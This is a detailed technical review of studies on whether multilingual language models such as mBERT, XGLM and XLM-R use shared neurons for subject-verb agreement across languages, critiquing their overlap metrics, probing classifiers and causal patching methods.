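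The number of sentences should match too, and its effect is hard to predict. When de Varda and Marelli repeated one analysis of mBERT with 224 training sentences per language instead of 640, the average overlap between two languages rose from 28.4 neurons to 33.8. This is surprising, because less data should produce noisier lists that overlap less. Perhaps a classifier trained on less data relies more on the strongest signals, which languages are more likely to share. Whatever the reason, sample size seems to affect which neurons rank highly as well as how noisy the ranking is.

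### Different scores can give different answers

Researchers use three main kinds of score to compare languages. The simplest is top-k overlap, the share of one language's top k units that are also in the other's top k. Intersection over union gives the same information when both lists have length k, but its values are lower. If the lists share s units, it equals s/(2k − s), so 39 shared neurons out of 100 give 39/161 = 0.24. A reader could therefore mistake 0.24 in one study and 39% in another for different amounts of overlap.

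Both scores ignore everything below the cutoff and treat first place the same as hundredth. The third kind of score avoids this by correlating the effects of all units. Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the effects, and Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. Here are some invented effects for a model with six attention heads:

| Head | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
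| French | 9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| English | 9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The Pearson correlation is above 0.99, because head A dominates in both languages. The Spearman correlation is −0.14, because the other five heads rank in the opposite order in the two languages. The top-3 lists share only head A, fewer than the 1.5 heads expected by chance, and their intersection over union is 0.2. If head A produces most of the agreement behavior, Pearson is the most sensible measure here, though its value depends almost entirely on that one head.

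Gidi and colleagues compared these scores on real models. Pearson correlation and the closely related cosine similarity showed their main result most consistently. Spearman correlation was noisier, as expected if many heads have effects near zero and their order is mostly random. They chose Pearson partly because it separated high from low sharing most clearly. That is reasonable, but choosing a score this way can make a pattern look cleaner than it is.

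Correlations should also be compared with a floor, the value expected by chance, and a ceiling, the value expected from complete sharing. Suppose that differences between layers account for 40% of the variation in each language's effects, and that both languages favour the same layers. The correlation will then be 0.4 even if the heads within each layer are unrelated. Shuffling the heads within each layer would estimate this floor. Correlating the effects from two samples of the same language would estimate the ceiling. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes a similar measure, the Spearman correlation between components' scores from repeated searches. Gidi and colleagues do not report a within-language ceiling, so it is hard to say how close their correlations are to complete sharing.

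They also drop the sign of each effect before calculating the correlation, to compare where the important heads are. Suppose head A had an effect of 9 in French and −9 in English, so that it promoted the correct verb form in French and suppressed it in English. The correlation between absolute values would still be above 0.99, but the correlation between signed effects would be close to −1.

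## Are the same neurons used in English, French, German and Dutch?

Mueller and colleagues (2022) were the first to apply causal mediation analysis to agreement in multilingual models. They translated Finlayson and colleagues' English test sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and measured each neuron's natural indirect effect. They deliberately chose languages that, apart from Finnish, are related to English, because dissimilar languages are unlikely to share agreement neurons if similar ones don't.

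Mueller and colleagues tested two multilingual models, mBERT and XGLM. XGLM was the only autoregressive model they knew of that was designed to be multilingual. Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, trained four sizes of XGLM on text in 30 languages. Mueller and colleagues used the smallest, which has 564 million parameters. It has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, which makes 25,600 neurons if we count them as in mBERT. For comparison, they also tested a monolingual encoder for each of the five languages: BERT (English), CamemBERT (French), GermanBERT, BERTje (Dutch) and FinnishBERT. Each has 9,984 neurons, like mBERT.

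Dutch is not one of XGLM's 30 training languages. According to Hugging Face's *XGLM-564M* page, the training text is 33% English, 6.8% Finnish, 3.6% German and 3.1% French, after the developers increased the share of languages with less text. XGLM must either have learned Dutch from stray text in its training data or rely on the similarity of Dutch to other languages, especially German, which has much the same present-tense endings. The XGLM results for Dutch are therefore harder to interpret than those for French and German.

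The study covers three constructions. In the simplest, the verb directly follows its subject. In the other two, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause comes between them and brings in an attractor:

| Language | Adjacent | Across a prepositional phrase | Across a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | The woman observes | The woman behind the cars observes | The woman that the guards like observes |
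| French | L'homme approuve | L'homme devant le chat approuve | L'homme que le chef suit approuve |
| German | Der Arzt weiß | Der Arzt nahe den Äpfeln weiß | Der Arzt den die Tiere vergeben weiß |
| Dutch | De schrijver begrijpt | De schrijver achter de fiets begrijpt | De schrijver die de ouder roept begrijpt |
| Finnish | Täti ymmärtää | Täti puiden lähellä ymmärtää | Täti jota luistelijat kehuvat ymmärtää |

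Mueller and colleagues used up to 200 sentences for each construction in each language, and treated singular and plural attractors separately. A program generated the sentences from word lists, which makes it less likely that a model has memorized them but also makes some of them strange. The German relative clause, for example, is about a doctor whom the animals forgive, and uses the wrong case (*vergeben* needs *dem*, not *den*).

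The sentences also mark the subject's number differently across languages. When "the doctor" becomes plural in English, only the noun changes. In German, *der Arzt* becomes *die Ärzte*, and in French, *l'homme* becomes *les hommes*, so the article changes too. Dutch keeps *de* for both numbers, and Finnish has no articles. A model can therefore get the subject's number from two words in French and German but only one in English. Some neurons could differ between languages for this reason alone, even if the model processes everything after the subject in the same way.

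### Similar layers

Mueller and colleagues took the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest indirect effects and plotted their average effect from the first layer to the last. In every language they found two curves, one for adjacent subjects and verbs and one for separated ones, as Finlayson and colleagues had in GPT-2. In mBERT and XGLM, the curve for a given construction looked much the same across languages, even for Finnish in mBERT. Mueller and colleagues had some reason to expect differences, because Finnish and German mark a noun's role with case, and earlier work had found that models learn agreement more easily in languages that do this.

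The curves of the single-language encoders differed more. This may be because training on many languages at once brings their agreement mechanisms into the same layers, but the single-language encoders differ in more than their language. Different teams trained them on different collections of text, and CamemBERT has a different design, RoBERTa. They also started from different random weights, which was enough to put the most important head in different layers in Yao and colleagues' ten versions of Pythia-410m. Two English BERTs might therefore also produce different curves. Without such a pair for comparison, we can't tell how much of the variation comes from the languages.

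The two curves in the encoders are also a puzzle. In GPT-2, part of the difference between adjacent and separated subjects arises because the model predicts the verb at the subject's own position when the subject is adjacent. This explanation doesn't apply to encoders, which predict the verb at the mask, a separate position to which attention has to bring the subject's number even when the two are next to each other. Mueller and colleagues left open whether the models have two agreement mechanisms or a single one whose output they use differently depending on the sentence.

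Two languages can have similar curves without sharing neurons. In XGLM, the top 5% of a layer is 51 neurons out of 1,024. English and French could rely on two separate sets of 51 and still produce similar curves if the average effects were similar. We would expect some similarity anyway, because a model has to recognize the words before it can find the subject, and find the subject before it can choose the verb form.

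### Mostly different neurons

Mueller and colleagues listed the 30 neurons with the largest indirect effects, in any layer, for each construction in each language. Within English, the lists for different constructions overlapped well above chance in both models. The amount of overlap varied, which suggests that some neurons serve agreement in general and others only particular constructions.

In XGLM, the English and French lists overlapped more than chance would predict for every pairing of constructions. In mBERT, they did so only when both lists came from sentences that separated the verb from its subject, with a prepositional phrase in at least one of the two. The results for English with German or Dutch were similar, but with less overlap. Every comparison involved English, so German and Dutch, the most closely related pair in the study, were not compared with each other. Finnish was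 not included.

With lists of only 30 neurons, even a very small overlap can be above chance. Two random lists share at least one neuron 8.6% of the time in mBERT, but only about 3.5% of the time in XGLM, which has more neurons. At the usual 5% threshold, a single shared neuron would therefore count as significant in XGLM but not in mBERT. Counting significant results exaggerates the difference between the models, but this can't explain all of it, since Mueller and colleagues also found that the overlap itself was generally larger in XGLM.

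There are also many comparisons, because treating singular and plural attractors separately gives five sentence types per language, and so 25 pairings for each pair of languages. In mBERT, we would expect about two of the 25 to share a neuron by chance. The few significant pairings in mBERT all involve the same construction, which makes them more convincing than the chance rate would suggest, but they are still weak evidence.

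The paper's abstract reports "significant neuron overlap across languages" in autoregressive models, but the body reports that even in XGLM, most agreement neurons are specific to one language. Overlap between languages was much lower than overlap between constructions in the same language. This is consistent with the abstract. If English and French shared three of their top 30 neurons in XGLM, that would be about 85 times the number expected by chance, but 90% of each list would still be different.

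Later papers tend to omit the qualification. For example, Gidi and colleagues cite Mueller and colleagues' study among those that found shared organization across languages. That is accurate for XGLM, but someone reading only the citation would probably expect much more sharing than the study found.

In XGLM, the English and French neurons overlapped no more when the construction was the same in both languages than when it was different. A neuron that helped the model get past a relative clause in both languages should have appeared mainly when both lists came from relative clauses. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the shared neurons may be general agreement neurons, not tied to any particular construction or language. But neurons that only register whether the subject noun is singular or plural would produce the same pattern, because every construction in the study requires the model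 to do this.

### Why English and French?

English is more closely related to German and Dutch than to French, yet it shared the most neurons with French. Mueller and colleagues point to vocabulary and word order. English and French share many words, and both put the verb before the object, although most French object pronouns come before the verb. German puts the verb second in main clauses and otherwise at the end.

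The test sentences, however, have the same word order in English, French, German and Dutch, so word order could matter only indirectly, through what the model learned from other sentences in its training text.

Shared vocabulary could lead the model to use the same neurons for a fairly superficial reason. XGLM uses one vocabulary of 250,000 tokens for all its languages, so a word spelled the same in English and French can be the same token and enter the network as the same vector. "Parent" and "parents" are spelled the same in both languages, as are many other nouns with a plural in *-s*. If such nouns were among the subjects, the same neurons would carry the difference between singular and plural in the lowest layer, whatever the model did afterwards. German plurals such as *Ärzte* rarely match English or French ones in this way.

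With verbs, shared spelling could have the opposite effect. "Observe" goes with a plural subject in English ("they observe") and a singular one in French (*il observe*). A neuron that only made this token more likely would help with plural subjects in English and singular subjects in French. Repeating the comparison without words that the two languages share could test how much vocabulary matters.

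### Are these really agreement neurons?

A neuron could rank high because it helps the model predict common word sequences, with no special role in grammar. Mueller and colleagues tested this in English with pairs of words that often occur together, such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer". They measured the preference

*y* = p(officer | coaxial) / p(cable | coaxial)

and then replaced "coaxial" with "police", just as they had replaced a singular subject with a plural one. The neurons with the largest indirect effects here are those that carry the association between the two words.

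They ran two more baselines based on meaning, one for adjacent words and one for words further apart. The first used adjectives that suit a particular noun, as in "red apple" and "square TV". The second put the noun first, as in "The apple is", and measured the preference between "red" and "square".

The top neurons for these tasks barely overlapped with the top agreement neurons in either model. This is good evidence that the agreement neurons don't just predict plausible next words. This result and the near-zero overlap in an mBERT with random weights also make it unlikely that a few neurons rank high on every task because of some quirk of the network.

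The baselines are less useful for distinguishing agreement from number. None of them contrasts singular with plural, so a neuron that represents "plural" for all purposes, including the choice between "this" and "these", would pass the test as easily as one that only links subjects to verbs. Mueller and colleagues say that their evidence for neurons specialized in syntax is not conclusive. They also ran the baselines only in English, so the baselines don't show what the high-ranking neurons do in the other languages.

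### Changing the words but not the grammar

Mueller and colleagues' method requires subjects and verbs that are single tokens. Many of the original words, such as "managers", are not, so some constructions had very few usable sentences. They therefore made a second set of sentences with shorter, more common words, such as "cats" and "see".

The grammar is the same in both sets, so if a neuron handles only grammar, it should rank equally high in both. For the same English construction, the two lists of 30 neurons should then be almost identical.

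The overlap between the neurons found with different sets of words was significant and fairly high, especially in XGLM, but clearly below 100%. It was also somewhat lower than the overlap between different constructions within one set of words. Mueller and colleagues concluded that particular words, and not only grammar, may account for a notable part of the overlap in their other comparisons. Alternatively, the same neurons may respond to both words and grammar. In the single-language encoders, the curves across layers hardly changed with the set of words, except in layer 11 of CamemBERT.

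However, noise alone would keep the overlap below 100%. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of noise for 67 grammatical phenomena in English, averaging over seven larger models. They split the sentences for each phenomenon into two halves of 500 pairs. For each half, they listed the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The two lists shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. Mueller and colleagues' lists were made differently, so these figures don't apply to them directly. But those lists are probably less stable, because they contain only 30 neurons and are based on at most 200 sentences. The drop in overlap when the words changed is therefore due partly to noise and partly to the words, in unknown proportions.

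The short-word test also gives a fairer baseline for comparing languages. Two English constructions from the same set use the same nouns and verbs, which may inflate their overlap. English and French sentences mostly use different words, so we should compare their overlap with that of the two English sets, where the words also differ. In XGLM, the overlap was still fairly high between the English sets but very low between languages. Different words can therefore explain only part of the gap, which supports the conclusion that most of XGLM's top agreement neurons are specific to one language. The case is weaker for mBERT, where changing the English words had a larger effect on the overlap.

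This evidence covers only the 30 top-ranked neurons, about 0.1% of XGLM. When Mueller and colleagues patched neurons in growing groups, the effect on English sentences with an adjacent subject and verb did not peak until they had patched 16.5% of the network. Two languages could therefore have different top-ranked neurons but share many lower-ranked ones.

### What single-token words leave out

Mueller and colleagues describe the restriction to single tokens as perhaps the greatest limitation of their method. They restrict it this way because the probabilities of two verb forms are hard to compare when the forms have different numbers of tokens. An autoregressive model assigns a sequence the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which is below 1, so longer sequences tend to be less likely regardless of grammar. For encoders, there is no principled way to make the comparison.

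The restriction rules out some models and languages. Mueller and colleagues had to leave out XLM-R, a newer encoder than mBERT, because its tokenizer splits too many of the nouns and verbs. Tokenizers also keep words whole mainly in languages with a lot of training text, and most of those languages are Indo-European. The study therefore can't show whether XGLM shares agreement neurons between, say, English and Swahili.

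The remaining words are also unusually common, and a model might learn the singular and plural forms of a common verb as two separate facts. The tokenizer may split a rarer verb such as "investigates" into "investigate" and "s". The model then has to produce the stem first and the ending at the next step, which is closer to applying a rule. Mueller and colleagues note that models may use a different mechanism for this. That mechanism could be more widely shared across languages than the one they measured, if the model represents "add the plural ending" in a general way, or less widely shared, because the endings differ between languages.

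The restriction also makes the languages harder to compare. A French verb may be one token while its German translation is two, so the words that remain can differ in meaning and frequency between languages. This could explain some of the difference between the lists of neurons.

Gidi and colleagues later relaxed the requirement for verbs, allowing several tokens as long as the two competing forms differ only in the last one. For example, if a tokenizer splits Spanish *hablo* ("I speak") and *habla* ("she speaks") into *habl* and an ending, the experimenter gives the model *habl* in both cases and compares its scores for *o* and *a*. This helped them cover 29 languages. The relaxed requirement still excludes pairs like "investigate" and "investigates" when the only difference is an extra token at the end.

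## What do encoder models share across English, French, German, Russian and Hebrew?

Mueller, Xia and Linzen left out XLM-R because its tokenizer splits too many verbs. De Varda and Marelli avoided this problem by giving mBERT and the base version of XLM-R complete sentences, including the verb. Half of the sentences had an agreement error. They recorded the activations at the verb, and if the tokenizer had split it, they averaged the vectors of its pieces. Their study therefore measures how the models respond to a correct or incorrect verb in the input, not which verb they would predict.

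The sentences came from CLAMS. Native or fluent speakers with training in linguistics wrote a small grammar for each of the five languages, and Mueller and colleagues generated the sentences from these grammars in 2020. De Varda and Marelli used two of the seven constructions. In the short-distance sentences, the verb directly follows its subject ("The author smiles"). In the long-distance sentences, a second verb comes much later ("The author knows many different foreign languages and likes to watch television shows"), and any error is in that second verb.

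For each language, they trained a logistic classifier to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones. The classifier multiplies the activation of each of a layer's 768 neurons by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. They ranked the neurons by the absolute value of their weights. They also ranked them without a classifier, using Antverg and Belinkov's method from *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), which ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations on correct and incorrect sentences.

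A neuron that only encodes number would be low in both rankings. Suppose a neuron is 1 when the verb is plural and 0 when it is singular. In a balanced set, half of the correct sentences and half of the incorrect ones have a plural verb, so the neuron averages 0.5 on both. The same is true of a neuron that tracks the subject's number. A linear classifier can't detect a mismatch by combining these two neurons either, so the model must already have compared subject and verb. The high-ranking neurons are therefore better described as responding to agreement errors than as carrying the subject's number to the verb. This makes the study a more direct test of agreement than Stańczak and colleagues' probe, which only had to recover the number of a single word.

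The classifiers were most accurate in the middle of the network. Averaged over the five languages, accuracy in mBERT peaked at layer 8 for short distances (87%) and layer 9 for long ones (95%). In XLM-R, it peaked at layer 7 for both (81% and 99%). De Varda and Marelli compared the top 100 neurons within these layers.

### How much do the lists overlap?

Two random lists of 100 would share 13 neurons. The table gives the average number shared by a pair of languages, with the fold enrichment (the ratio to chance) in brackets:

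| Model and distance | Ranking | All ten pairs | Pairs without Hebrew | Pairs with Hebrew | Neurons on all five lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, short | Classifier | 24.6 (1.89) | 28.7 | 18.5 | 3 |
| mBERT, long | Classifier | 28.4 (2.18) | 32.8 | 21.8 | 4 |
| XLM-R, short | Classifier | 28.6 (2.20) | 28.7 | 28.5 | 6 |
| XLM-R, long | Classifier | 42.1 (3.23) | 52.2 | 27.0 | 10 |
| mBERT, short | No classifier | 33.1 (2.54) | 38.2 | 25.5 | 3 |
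| mBERT, long | No classifier | 42.9 (3.29) | 47.8 | 35.5 | 10 |
| XLM-R, short | No classifier | 24.2 (1.86) | 29.7 | 16.0 | 4 |
| XLM-R, long | No classifier | 57.5 (4.42) | 67.0 | 43.3 | 27 |

(De Varda and Marelli's text gives 3.33 and 2.74 for two of these ratios. Three pairs that share 30 neurons went into the averages with a ratio of 3.30 instead of 2.30.)

The overlap is well above chance in every row, and in mBERT it is far larger than Mueller, Xia and Linzen found. The classifiers' weights for all the neurons in a layer also correlate between languages, most strongly in layers 7 and 8, so the overlap isn't an effect of the cutoff at 100. But two languages' lists usually share fewer than half their neurons. The exception is XLM-R at long distances, where two languages other than Hebrew share 52 or 67 of their top 100, depending on the ranking. De Varda and Marelli did not compare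 two samples of the same language, so we can't tell how close the overlap is to complete sharing.

De Varda and Marelli conclude that languages share more at long distances than at short ones, and more in XLM-R than in mBERT. The first claim holds in all four comparisons in the table. It also holds when they cut the long-distance sets to the size of the short-distance ones, which raises the overlap in mBERT and leaves an average of 37.5 shared neurons in XLM-R. The second claim depends on how they rank the neurons. When they rank them without a classifier, the languages share fewer neurons in XLM-R than in mBERT at short distances (24.2 against 33.1), although they describe their main results as robust to the ranking method.

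De Varda and Marelli suggest that more complex sentences draw more heavily on the parts of the network that languages share. However, a model could detect the errors in their long-distance sentences by comparing two verbs, without tracking the subject. In "The author knows many different foreign languages and like to watch television shows", the wrong verb, "like", clashes with "knows" as well as with "author". Mueller and colleagues had noted that the earlier verb in such sentences is a clue to the right form. The extra overlap between languages may come from neurons that respond to a mismatch between verbs.

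Differences in how concentrated the weights are may also explain part of the pattern. In the four classifier rows, from top to bottom, the top 100 neurons hold 35%, 43%, 49% and 58% of the total weight in their layer, and the overlap rises in the same order. When the weight is spread more thinly, the choice of the top 100 is more arbitrary, which lowers the overlap even between languages that use the same mechanism.

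### Why does Hebrew share less?

Pairs that include Hebrew share clearly fewer neurons in seven of the eight rows. With the classifier ranking, five pairs fail to exceed chance significantly, and four of them include Hebrew. (The fifth is German and Russian in mBERT at short distances, with 17 shared neurons.)

De Varda and Marelli offer two explanations, which they call speculative. The first is that Hebrew is a Semitic language, while the other four are Indo-European. The second is that Hebrew forms words differently, by putting vowels between the consonants of a root. In CLAMS, for example, "sleeps" is *yashen* with a singular subject and *yeshenim* with a plural one. A tokenizer cuts words into consecutive fragments, so French *parle* and *parlent* can easily share one, but two forms of a Hebrew verb may have none in common.

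Noise in the Hebrew lists can't be the main reason they overlap less with the others, at least in XLM-R. Noise is a possible explanation because the models handle Hebrew badly, and a noisy list would overlap less with every other list. When Mueller and colleagues masked the verb in the simplest CLAMS sentences, mBERT chose the right form in 70% of the Hebrew cases, compared with 100% in English and French (though only 20 Hebrew pairs had verbs in its vocabulary). But in XLM-R, Hebrew overlapped less when its classifier was more accurate. At short distances the classifier was right only 64% of the time, and Hebrew shared as many neurons as the other languages did. At long distances it was right 95% of the time, and Hebrew shared about half as many.

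A Semitic language can share neurons with European languages. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports significant overlap between Arabic, which like Hebrew builds words from consonant roots, and English, Portuguese, Polish and Russian in the 30 mBERT neurons most informative about number. However, that result concerns the number of single words. Languages may share the representation of "plural" more easily than the detection of an agreement error. A different script isn't enough to explain the gap either, because Russian overlaps heavily with French in both models at long distances.

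### One neuron on its own

De Varda and Marelli also looked for single neurons that matter in all five languages. They averaged the size of each neuron's weight across the languages and picked four neurons with high averages, two in each model. The best was neuron 5066, in layer 6 of XLM-R.

They tested neuron 5066 on a construction that had not been used to select it, with sentences like "The surgeons behind the architect smile". For each language, they trained a new classifier on the neuron's activation alone, using 8,960 of these sentences, and tested it on another 2,240. The classifiers were right 64% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 84% in French, so the other four languages averaged only about 59%. The other three neurons averaged between 53% and 59%.

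Information about errors is evidently spread across many neurons. De Varda and Marelli repeated the test with 30 randomly chosen neurons from each layer, and most of these samples also beat chance. In Russian they did about as well as neuron 5066.

To test a language that had not influenced the choice of neurons, the researchers generated 3,200 Italian sentences. Neuron 5066 again reached 64%, while random neurons from its layer averaged 51%. This is good evidence that the neuron responds to agreement errors beyond the five original languages. But each language again had its own classifier, so the neuron could still respond to errors in opposite directions in French and Italian.

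### What did they remove, and from where?

To test whether neuron 5066 was necessary, De Varda and Marelli trained classifiers on the whole layer with and without it. Accuracy did not change significantly in any language. It stayed at 100% in French and German, and the largest change was in Hebrew, where the classifier without the neuron got six more of the 2,240 sentences right. The result was the same for the other three neurons. They conclude that these neurons are "not decisive in agreement processing".

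The experiment removed neuron 5066 only from the classifier's input. XLM-R itself processed the sentence as usual, and no later layer received a changed value. The test therefore measures whether the other 767 neurons contain the same information, and it doesn't support a conclusion about how the model processes agreement.

Suppose neurons A and B have identical activations, but the model's next layer uses only A. If an experimenter deletes A from the classifier's input, the classifier can use B with no loss of accuracy. If the experimenter instead sets A to zero inside the model, the model makes errors, because the next layer's weights are fixed and it can't use B. A classifier might also be able to detect errors only from a neuron that the model doesn't use.

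mBERT provides a real example of how far a classifier and a model can differ. The table compares how often mBERT chose the right verb after a prepositional phrase when Mueller and colleagues masked it, and how often a classifier that read all of layer 8 recognized a right or wrong verb in the same construction:

| Language | mBERT chooses the masked verb | Classifier judges the visible verb |
|---|---|---|
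| English | 92% | 95% |
| German | 95% | 100% |
| French | 57% | 100% |
| Hebrew | 62% | 90% |
| Russian | 56% | 98% |

In French, the classifier is perfectly accurate, while the model barely beats chance. The tasks differ slightly, since the classifier can use activations at a visible verb and the masked test covers only verbs in mBERT's vocabulary. The classifier also trained on thousands of sentences with the same small set of words. Even so, a classifier's success is very weak evidence that the model can use the same information to pick a verb.

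Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, removed number information from the English version of BERT. They trained a linear probe to read number from a layer's activations, erased the direction the probe had found, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover number. They then ran the remaining layers on the altered activations and checked BERT's predictions for the masked verb. Accuracy fell, so BERT does use number information that a linear probe can find. Erasing this information at the subject lowered accuracy only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the masked verb lowered accuracy only after layer 9, which suggests that the information has moved from the subject to the verb by then.

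Lasri and colleagues found that BERT uses different directions for number in nouns and verbs. Erasing the noun directions at the verb's position had almost no effect. They also trained a probe on nouns and verbs together. It predicted number almost perfectly for both, but erasing the directions it found made little difference at the masked verb. So an accurate probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use at that position.

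They also found that, from layer 6 upwards, probes for visible and masked verbs identified closely aligned directions, which is reassuring about de Varda and Marelli's use of visible verbs. If the multilingual models resemble English BERT in this respect, layers 7 to 9 encode number in much the same way whether or not the verb is masked. This may not be true of agreement errors, which can't occur while the verb is masked.

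### Do good classifiers find the neurons that the model uses?

Antverg and Belinkov had already studied this question in mBERT and XLM-R, for number and other grammatical properties of single words. They compared three ways of ranking neurons. The first uses the weights of a linear classifier, the second uses a classifier that assumes each neuron's activations follow a bell curve, and the third, their own, uses only the differences between average activations.

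The bell-curve ranking gave the best classification accuracy for small sets of neurons, and the linear ranking for large sets. The ranking made without a classifier usually did worse than both. But accuracy was a poor measure of a ranking. The bell-curve classifier was often more accurate with its neurons in random or even reverse order than the linear classifier was with its own best neurons. Antverg and Belinkov found that the bell-curve classifier tended to memorize which words had which label.

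They then changed neurons in layer 2, 7 or 12 of the models and let the rest of the network run. In English, Spanish and French, they counted how often the output was the same word in the other number, such as "doctor" for "doctors". In most cases, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layer 7 or 12, without changing the output. When the output did change, it was mostly to common words or stray punctuation.

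Pushing the neurons towards the other number worked much better. To turn a singular word into a plural one, they set

new activation = old activation + α × (plural average − singular average)

where α is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and shrinks to 0 for the lowest-ranked one they changed. The table gives the percentage of words that changed number and nothing else, once changing more neurons stopped helping:

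| Model and language | Classifier weights, layer 7 | No classifier, layer 7 | Classifier weights, layer 12 | No classifier, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, English | 9 | 11 | 11 | 17 |
| mBERT, Spanish | 26 | 25 | 23 | 40 |
| mBERT, French | 18 | 20 | 7 | 33 |
| XLM-R, English | 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| XLM-R, Spanish | 23 | 23 | 33 | 33 |
| XLM-R, French | 20 | 27 | 30 | 31 |

The bell-curve ranking had been the best for classifying with few neurons, but it usually changed the fewest words. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but is not the same. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar difference for other behaviours. Removing features that both a probe and the model used changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

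De Varda and Marelli chose the ranking that uses no classifier because Antverg and Belinkov had found it better at identifying neurons the model uses. For number, the table clearly supports this only in the last layer of mBERT. In layer 7, close to where de Varda and Marelli made their comparisons, the two rankings perform nearly equally in mBERT, and in XLM-R the ranking without a classifier is better mainly for French.

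The test also favours this ranking by design. The ranking puts the neurons with the largest difference between averages first, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that difference, so the top-ranked neurons are moved the most. With α as high as 8, the intervention can also move a neuron far outside its normal range, so a change in the output shows that the neuron can influence a word's number, but not that it normally does.

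Antverg and Belinkov changed the number of a word at its own position, with no subject and verb to match. Their results can't show whether the neurons that respond to agreement errors also help a model choose a verb, and de Varda and Marelli did not intervene on those neurons. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) cites de Varda and Marelli's study together with Mueller, Xia and Linzen's as evidence that multilingual models have shared units, but only Mueller, Xia and Linzen ranked neurons by how changing them affected the verb.

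## Why do encoder and autoregressive models give different results?

The findings on encoders seem to conflict. Mueller and colleagues patched neurons and found that English and French shared some of their top neurons in XGLM, an autoregressive model, but almost none in mBERT, an encoder. De Varda and Marelli ranked neurons without patching and found that languages overlapped well above chance in mBERT and usually more in XLM-R, another encoder. Mueller and colleagues suggest that models trained to fill in blanks represent sentence structure differently from models trained to predict the next word. This may explain why XGLM and mBERT gave different results, but the two models also differ in size, training text and tokenizer, and the two studies used very different tests.

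### How many neurons does agreement involve?

Mueller and colleagues also measured how widely each model spreads agreement over its neurons. They ranked the neurons by natural indirect effect and patched the top batch all at once (96 neurons in mBERT, 128 in XGLM). They then added the next batch, and so on until they had patched the whole network, at which point the effect equals the total effect. The table gives the share of neurons they had patched when the effect was largest, for sentences in which the verb directly follows its subject:

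| Language | Single-language encoder | mBERT | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8% | 8.7% | 16.5% |
| French | 10.6% | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| German | 8.7% | 6.7% | 18.0% |
| Dutch | 5.8% | 2.9% | 37.5% |

They conclude that agreement involves a smaller share of neurons in encoders. GPT-2, which peaked at 25.0% in English, fits this pattern. French does not fit it, because the effect peaked later in mBERT than in XGLM. The gap is widest in Dutch, which XGLM was not trained on.

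The effect can peak late even if only a few neurons matter much. If each neuron acted independently, the effect would grow as long as the next neuron on the list helped at all, and it would peak where the neurons started to reduce it. The position of the peak would then equal the number of neurons that help, however little. If ten neurons produced nearly all of the effect and 4,000 others helped very slightly, the peak would be at 4,010.

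Sentence structure also matters. When a relative clause containing a singular noun separated the subject from the verb, almost every added batch of XGLM neurons increased the effect.

The models differ in how many neurons help with agreement, but this doesn't explain the difference in overlap. The English effect peaked at about 864 neurons in mBERT and 4,224 in XGLM, so a list of the top 30 covers 3.5% of the helpful neurons in mBERT and only 0.7% in XGLM. If both models shared neurons between languages to the same degree, we would expect the sharing to be easier to detect from these short lists in mBERT.

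### Do weak neurons cancel out strong ones?

In mBERT, when the subject and verb were adjacent, changing "the doctor" to "the doctors" seemed to leave the preference between "observes" and "observe" almost unchanged, a total effect close to zero. But patching a chosen subset of neurons multiplied the ratio *y* by 341 on average, an effect of about 340.

Mueller and colleagues explain this by proposing that the effects of different neurons cancel out. Some neurons strongly promote the correct verb, but many more weakly suppress it, perhaps because they serve other purposes, such as predicting common word combinations. The researchers conclude that tests of encoders' output underestimate their sensitivity to syntax.

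This is arithmetically possible. Multiplying *y* by 341 raises its natural logarithm by 5.83. If 864 neurons contributed equally, each would add 0.0067. The other 9,120 could cancel the total increase by subtracting 0.0006 each, which would lower *y* by less than 0.1% per neuron.

However, the ratio score exaggerates the contrast. Finlayson and colleagues show that the total effect for a pair of prompts can be written as

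total effect = *r*(singular) × *r*(plural) − 1

where *r* is the probability of the correct verb form divided by that of the wrong one. If the correct form is three times as probable for both subjects, the total effect is 3 × 3 − 1 = 8. That is close to zero on a scale that runs to 340, yet such a model chooses the right verb every time. This may be why mBERT could get the simplest English sentences in CLAMS all correct and still have a total effect near zero here.

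The peak of 340 is also an average of ratios, so a few sentences with extreme values could account for most of it. The near-zero total effect can't include such outliers, because even one would have raised the average.

Choosing the subset for its effect is also a problem. Patching only the neurons that push towards the plural, and leaving those that push the other way at their singular values, puts the model in a state that no real sentence produces, even though each value is natural on its own. Even a change unrelated to number, such as replacing "the doctor" with "the teacher", would alter thousands of activations. Some of these changes would happen to favour "observe" and others "observes", and patching only the first group could have a large effect.

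Repeating the procedure with such a change would show how much of the 340 comes from selection, but Mueller and colleagues report no such control. If selection were the whole explanation, we would expect about half of the neurons to help and the effect to peak at around 50% of neurons. In mBERT it peaked between 3% and 30%, which is some evidence that the subset encodes grammatical number. This evidence is rough because neurons in different layers don't act independently.

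Mueller and colleagues also found cancellation in XGLM, an autoregressive model, when the subject and verb were adjacent. A group of neurons helped strongly, and many more weakly opposed them. mBERT's ranking is still meaningful despite cancellation. If its top 30 neurons were mostly noise, the lists for different English constructions would overlap less than they do.

### Which differences could matter?

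No comparison so far isolates the training objective:

| Comparison | Roughly the same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT and XGLM (Mueller and colleagues) | Test method, sentence types | Objective, reading direction, size, training text, tokenizer |
| English BERT and GPT-2 (Mueller and colleagues) | Test method, sentence types | Objective, reading direction, size, training text, tokenizer |
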